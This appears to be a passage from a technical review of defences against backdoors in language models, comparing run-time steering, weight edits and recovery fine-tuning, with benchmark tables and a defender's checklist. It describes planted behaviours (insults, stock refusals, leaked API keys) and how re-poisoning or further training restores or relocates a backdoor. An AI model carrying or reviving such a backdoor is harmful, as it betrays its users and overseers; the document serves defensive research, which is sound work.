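Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, propose a run-time method called CS-ADS, which builds steering vectors by comparing relatively benign settings with relatively poisoned ones. The idea is that two prompts can activate a backdoor to a similar degree while carrying different amounts of the same benign meaning. In a simplified case, their activations might be 2s + t and s + t, where s is the benign meaning and t is the backdoor signal. Subtracting the second from the first leaves s, a direction the defender can use to steer the model back towards a normal answer.

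Zhong and colleagues report that CS-ADS works against several recent attacks and can outperform steering vectors built from a safety dataset. These claims are about suppressing attacks, so they don't show how much the steering affects clean prompts. Kim and colleagues list CS-ADS among defences that use a clean reference model, but Zhong and colleagues say it needs no auxiliary model or dataset.

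A defender may also be able to reuse a vector from another model instead of estimating a new direction in a large one. Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues found that models of different sizes have loosely corresponding internal representations if they learned from similar data. They trained autoencoders to translate activations from one model to another, then used steering vectors to transfer safe behaviour between them.

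Errors in the translation could further harm behaviour on ordinary prompts. If the translated vector is v + e, where v is the correct vector and e is the error, steering subtracts both v and e from every clean activation. Similarly, ablating a translated direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the true one leaves 19% of a signal along the true direction (1 − 0.9²) and also removes some unrelated information.

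#### Comparing the two forms directly

In the NEEDLE study, Kim and colleagues used run-time ablation to test their refusal directions and weight edits to remove the backdoors. They did not compare run-time and permanent removal of the same backdoor direction, and all the competing defences they tested involve fine-tuning. The closest precedents are from Arditi and colleagues, who removed refusal from both activations and weights, and Karayalçin et al., who intervened on both activations and parameters in image classifiers.

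Yang and colleagues compared OrthoPurify with two run-time defences for vision-language models, PurMM and CleanSight. All three reduced the success rate of the BadNet attack to 0%. For TrojVLM, which inserts the planted phrase into an otherwise normal caption, the success rate was 50.0% with PurMM, 11.7% with CleanSight and 0% with OrthoPurify. The run-time methods work differently from OrthoPurify, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of editing the weights.

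OrthoPurify uses less total compute than PurMM after 16 queries and less than CleanSight after 68. It took 46 seconds of GPU time in one test. If the comparison uses that figure, PurMM adds about 2.9 seconds to each query and CleanSight about 0.7 seconds. Projecting out a single direction would add far less time.

When a single direction is removed by editing the full set of matrices, the derivation already predicts how run-time steering and weight editing compare. An experiment would be more useful for an edit like NEEDLE's, which covers only some layers and uses a different direction in each. The defender could apply both methods to the same model with the same directions, then compare the share of good answers to triggered prompts and the KL divergence on clean prompts.

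### Whether the removal survives further training

A permanent edit may not survive later fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and they list further fine-tuning and renewed poisoning as questions for future work.

Nothing in ordinary fine-tuning stops a matrix from learning to write along b again. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a matrix's output, the gradient for the matrix is gzᵀ, and its component along b is

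bᵀ(gzᵀ) = (b · g)zᵀ

This is zero only if b · g or z is zero. Training on clean data may do little to make the model write along b, but new poisoned data could push it strongly to do so. NEEDLE also changes only the matrices that write to the stream, so the parts of later layers that responded to the backdoor direction keep their weights. An attacker might only need to restore the signal.

Run-time ablation lasts as long as the software applies it. If the defender keeps it active during training, the gradient for each matrix is Pgzᵀ, which has no component along b. But training could still teach the model to produce the planted behaviour through another direction.

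Yang and colleagues repaired LLaVA models that had been backdoored with the BadNet and TrojVLM attacks, then fine-tuned them on 10 to 500 poisoned examples to see how easily the backdoor returned. As few as 50 examples restored a high attack success rate in models repaired with pruning-based defences, but the rate rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify. They attribute the difference to how much of the backdoor's structure each defence leaves in the weights. OrthoPurify left at most 17% of the squared size of the attacker's update along the selected directions, while the competing post-training defences left at least 93%.

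This result may not apply to NEEDLE, which edits different matrices by a different method. The test also measures resistance to an attacker with new poisoned data. A defender who fine-tunes the repaired model on clean data should measure ASR again afterwards, and can calculate bᵀW for each edited matrix to check whether it writes along the backdoor direction again.

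## Fine-tuning to restore capability after the edit

If an edit has made the model worse at ordinary tasks, the defender can try to restore its ability by fine-tuning it on ordinary examples. This can be quick, as the simplest recipe in the NEEDLE study makes five passes over 100 examples, or about 60 updates. The risk of new damage is a bigger drawback than the training time, because fine-tuning can weaken refusal, change how the model answers ordinary prompts and let the backdoor return.

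### When recovery training is worth it

A careful edit may leave little to recover. NEEDLE lowered benchmark performance by less than 1% on average, and removing other directions, such as the refusal direction, has typically lowered scores by a few points on some benchmarks and barely changed them on others. Fine-tuning can easily change the model more than the edit did. On Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning produced an average KL divergence of 0.54 on clean prompts, compared with 0.03 for NEEDLE.

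Fine-tuning makes more sense if the loss is too large to be due to chance and a gentler edit can't avoid it. Editing every layer of Gemma reduced its capability by 4.05%, for example, but leaving the early layers unedited would have avoided nearly all of that loss.

Fine-tuning can also repair damage from the attack that removing a direction may not undo. The two Qwen models with the insult backdoor scored 49% and 50% on ARC-Challenge, while the other four backdoored Qwen models scored 57% to 58%. NEEDLE left the two low scores almost unchanged. The four fine-tuning defences that Kim and colleagues tested raised them to between 54% and 59%.

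### Clean answers or the model's own replies

The defender can train the model on good answers from a dataset, or on the replies that the model gave to clean prompts before the edit. If y is a dataset's answer to the clean prompt x, the first option minimises

−log p_θ′(y | x)

where θ′ is the edited model. The second option minimises

KL(p_θ(· | x) ‖ p_θ′(· | x))

where θ is the backdoored model before the edit, and the average runs over the positions in its own replies.

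Both losses push each token's raw score in proportion to the target probability minus the model's current probability. Suppose the model originally opened its replies with "Certainly" 70% of the time and "Here" 30% of the time, and the dataset's answer opens with "Here". The table gives the push on each score, with "Certainly" first.

| Probabilities after the edit | Training on the dataset's answer | Training on the pre-edit probabilities |
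|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 (no damage) | −0.7 and +0.7 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (some damage) | −0.5 and +0.5 | +0.2 and −0.2 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's answer changes the model even when the edit did no harm, and in the second row it moves the model further from its original behaviour. Training on the pre-edit probabilities only moves the model back toward that behaviour, so they are the better target for repairing damage from the edit.

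The pre-edit model's replies are a poor target for repairing damage from the attack, because that model already has the damage. Before any defence, the Gemma models with the insult backdoor gave harmful answers to 48% and 64% of harmful requests, and a model trained to copy them would learn to do the same. The defender should also discard any clean reply that contains the planted behaviour. If the original model is available, using its replies avoids both problems.

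A reasonable training set would combine several kinds of prompt:

| Prompts | Target | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests, including the tasks that got worse | The pre-edit model's replies | Restore ability with little other change |
| Harmful requests | Safe refusals | Keep refusal intact |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | Helpful answers | Prevent false refusals |
| Ordinary requests with the trigger added | The pre-edit model's replies to the same requests without it | Keep the backdoor from returning |

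### The fine-tuning defences in the NEEDLE study

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models as an alternative to editing them, so their results don't show what this kind of training would do after an edit.

All four defences continue training the adapter that carries the backdoor on the answers in Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses 100 ordinary examples. Overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT) uses the same examples but inserts the trigger into each prompt. CROW adds its consistency penalty and trains at five times the learning rate. BD-VAX suppresses suspicious components first, then fine-tunes on 200 examples.

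The table gives averages over six backdoors per model. Negative capability losses are improvements.

| Model and defence | ASR | Capability loss | Change in harmful responses | KL, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: SFT | 69.25% | −0.77% | +1.44 points | 0.54 |
| Gemma: OSFT | 29.42% | −0.70% | +5.96 points | 0.50 |
| Gemma: CROW | 5.00% | 14.80% | +19.78 points | 0.64 |
| Gemma: BD-VAX | 37.58% | −1.64% | +6.49 points | 0.73 |
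| Qwen: SFT | 65.42% | −2.00% | −2.43 points | 0.57 |
| Qwen: OSFT | 29.58% | −1.90% | +3.44 points | 0.55 |
| Qwen: CROW | 63.25% | 4.49% | +3.55 points | 0.38 |
| Qwen: BD-VAX | 27.75% | −3.89% | +1.35 points | 0.69 |

On Qwen, BD-VAX improved capability more than any other defence but left more than a quarter of attacks working. On Gemma, CROW removed most of the backdoors but seriously damaged both capability and refusal. SFT used the same 100 examples without that loss of capability, so the damage probably came from CROW's penalty or its higher learning rate.

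Kim and colleagues measure KL from the backdoored model, so KL also rises when a defence reverses damage from the attack. BD-VAX's two highest KLs on Qwen, 0.99 and 0.95, were for the insult models, whose benchmark scores improved most.

The averages also appear to leave out the models with the API-key backdoor, for which OSFT, CROW and BD-VAX had KLs of only 0.05 to 0.18. The study tested those models on coding prompts and the others on Alpaca prompts. Training on Alpaca answers probably changes replies to similar prompts most, so the measured KL will depend on how closely the test prompts resemble the training data.

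#### Which backdoors survived

Clean examples alone give the model little reason to change what it does after a trigger. Here is the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across the four models with each planted behaviour:

| Planted behaviour | SFT | OSFT | CROW | BD-VAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0–22.5% | 0–1% | 0–10.5% | 0–15% |
| Stock refusal | 92–100% | 0.5% | 1.5–93.5% | 3–96.5% |
| API key | 95–99% | 84–91.5% | 0–95.5% | 12.5–74% |

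Supervised fine-tuning mostly removed the insult but barely affected the other two, so a defender can't assume that ordinary fine-tuning will remove whatever remains after an edit.

OSFT needs training prompts that set off the backdoor. It removed the stock refusal almost completely because the trigger makes the model refuse general instructions like those in Alpaca. The API key appears only in replies to coding requests, and few Alpaca instructions are likely to ask for code. The backdoored model already answers the rest normally, so fine-tuning has nothing to correct. OSFT might have worked much better against the API key backdoor with coding prompts.

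Training on triggered prompts can also affect refusal. OSFT trains a model with the refusal backdoor to answer prompts it used to refuse, and the training examples include no harmful requests that it should still decline. This may explain the large rise in harmful responses described earlier.

### How an average hides a trade

The average capability figures conceal some large changes. This is what SFT did to the Gemma model with the API-key backdoor and the BadNet trigger:

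| Benchmark | Before | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 71.97% | 74.80% |
| GSM8K | 75.59% | 66.72% |
| MMLU | 57.58% | 56.82% |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.39% | 53.58% |
| IFEval | 73.01% | 74.49% |
| Mean | 66.11% | 65.28% |

The mean score fell by less than a point, but the mathematics score fell by nearly 9 points, well beyond what chance could explain. The gain on HellaSwag is also too large to be chance. The harmful-response rate rose from 23.1% to 37.9%, or about 111 more harmful answers, and the backdoor still worked on 98% of triggered prompts.

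Mathematics scores fell by 3 to 9 points in all four models with the API-key backdoor. One possible reason is that the models learned to write out less of their working, since Alpaca's answers tend to be short. If so, including worked solutions in the training data would help.

SFT also made the six Gemma models more alike. Their HellaSwag scores ranged from 70.6% to 75.1% beforehand and from 74.8% to 75.6% afterwards. In the four models without the refusal backdoor, harmful-response rates ranged from 23% to 64% beforehand and from 35% to 42% afterwards. The models seem to have moved towards the level of performance and caution that the Alpaca examples encourage. This can improve a badly damaged model, but it can also worsen one that started out better or safer than that level.

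The average change in harmful responses obscures this. For Gemma, SFT's average is only +1.44 points, but the individual changes range from −22.2 to +14.8.

### Methods with a built-in repair stage

BD-VAX, which Li and Kim introduced in 2026, ends with fine-tuning. In Kim and colleagues' version, the defender first trains six pairs of models. One model in each pair is trained on 500 clean examples, and the other is also trained on 500 examples of a made-up backdoor whose trigger and target are unlike the real ones. The differences between the models' weights show which parts tend to change when a model acquires a backdoor. The method selects the top 35% of channels in the MLP layers for suppression, then repairs the model by fine-tuning it on 200 clean examples.

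Suppressing parts of so many channels could do a lot of damage, which is presumably why the method needs a repair stage. Kim and colleagues report results only for the models after fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much ability the suppression removed and how much the fine-tuning restored.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, present a method called Locphylax, which also doesn't require the attacker's trigger. The defender first plants two new backdoors in the suspect model, both with the harmless reply "What can I say". An extra term in the loss pulls the activations for the two new triggers together in the last layer. The researchers found that the attacker's trigger then tended to produce the same harmless reply. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to give normal answers again, minimising

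−log p(y | x) − log p(y | τ(x))

where y is the clean answer and τ now inserts one of the new triggers. The first term preserves ordinary behaviour, and the second removes the new backdoors and, with them, the attacker's.

The main tests of Locphylax used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three triggers: a short word, a phrase and a passage of Shakespeare. The models classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the backdoor made them start their replies with "Aha". Each model's average attack success rate (ASR) was initially between 95% and 99%, and Locphylax cut the overall average to 4.41%. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data left averages of 41% to 90%, so here too, clean examples alone often failed to remove the backdoor.

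Lin and colleagues report that clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.47 points compared with the backdoored model, and in one case it rose by 2.76 points. The average MMLU score rose from 63.44% to 63.65%. These are good results, but they cover only sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, and the study did not measure KL divergence.

Locphylax was less effective when the trigger was a sentence structure instead of fixed text. In a test on Llama with AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, 23% of attacks using a sentence-structure trigger still worked. Clean accuracy in the same test was 99.61%, which presumably means the model still refused nearly all harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

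A defender who already knows the trigger can skip the first stage and use the recovery loss directly, with τ inserting the real trigger. This combines SFT with OSFT. A defender who uses Locphylax should check afterwards that the two new triggers no longer have any effect.

### Ability lost along with the backdoor

An attacker's training might also teach the model something useful, in which case removing the backdoor could take some of that away. Das and colleagues suggest this explains their results with Llama 2. CROW substantially lowered their backdoored models' MMLU scores, but CleanGen, which replaces suspicious tokens in the reply with a clean model's choices, did not. Some of the models scored higher with CleanGen than the original model did. The researchers infer that backdoor training had improved these models, and that CROW disrupted weights that served both the backdoor and the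 new ability.

The evidence for this is weak. Without any defence, the same kinds of model generally scored below the original model, so there was no visible gain for a defence to remove. CROW also damaged Gemma's general performance in the NEEDLE study, which suggests that the method itself may be harmful. Das and colleagues say the question needs further study.

Defenders should check whether removing a backdoor has weakened a skill the model learned alongside it. For example, someone who fine-tunes a model for legal work might plant a backdoor at the same time. If removing it makes the model worse at legal questions, fine-tuning on general instructions is unlikely to restore that ability. The recovery data should include legal questions, and the defender should compare the repaired model with the backdoored one on them.

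Removal can also overshoot. After CROW, some models that Das and colleagues had trained to favour a topic became more hostile to it than the original model was. Further training on neutral answers might correct this, but only if the defender checks how the model writes about the topic, not just whether the planted bias remains.

### Keeping the edit in place during training

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo a weight edit, as noted earlier, but a defender can prevent it from doing so directly. Suppose the recovery adapter adds BA to an edited matrix W*, where B and A are two small matrices that the training adjusts. The edit guarantees that bᵀW* = 0, where b is the backdoor direction, so

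bᵀ(W* + BA) = (bᵀB)A

This stays at zero if bᵀB = 0. The defender can enforce that after every update by replacing B with

B − b(bᵀB)

Removing the refusal directions from B in the same way would stop the adapter from changing the matrix's output along those directions for a given input. Kim and colleagues describe a related method, GuardSpace, which restricts adapter updates so that the model's outputs on harmful prompts stay the same.

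Under the constraint, if the lost ability depended on the component that the edit erased, training has to restore it in another way. The backdoor could also still return along a different direction or through a layer that the defender didn't edit.

Lin and colleagues show that further training can move a backdoor within the network. They disabled attention heads one at a time in a Qwen model and measured how far the attack success rate fell. The heads that mattered most to the attacker's trigger were originally in layer 18. After the researchers planted their own backdoors, the most important heads were in layer 4. Recovery training on clean data is much less likely to cause such a large shift, but a defender who checks only the edited layers could miss it if it happened.

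### Checks after every recovery run

A recovery run produces a new model, so the test results for the edited model no longer apply. The defender should save a copy of the edited model first, then repeat the following checks after each run:

1. Measure ASR on new triggered prompts that meet all the backdoor's conditions, such as a request for code. Grade the replies as well, and include variants of the trigger that were not in the recovery data.
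2. Test harmful requests, both plain and adversarial, along with harmless requests that sound dangerous. Count how many replies changed in each direction.
3. Calculate KL on clean prompts from both the pre-edit model and the edited one. Use some prompts that resemble the recovery data and some that don't.
4. Compare each benchmark separately, including the task that prompted the recovery training.
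5. Calculate bᵀW for the edited matrices, then estimate the backdoor direction again at every layer to see whether the trigger's signal has grown or moved.

Saving the model every ten updates or so lets the defender run the quicker tests on each copy and keep the earliest one that has recovered enough. If the attack success rate or the number of harmful responses rises along with the benchmark scores, the defender can change the data and start again from the edited model, since training the latest copy further would make it harder to tell which run caused the problem.

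The final fine-tuned model needs to be tested on fresh prompts, as does the choice of layers and strength. If it does no better on them than the edited model did before fine-tuning, it is safer to use the edited model without fine-tuning.
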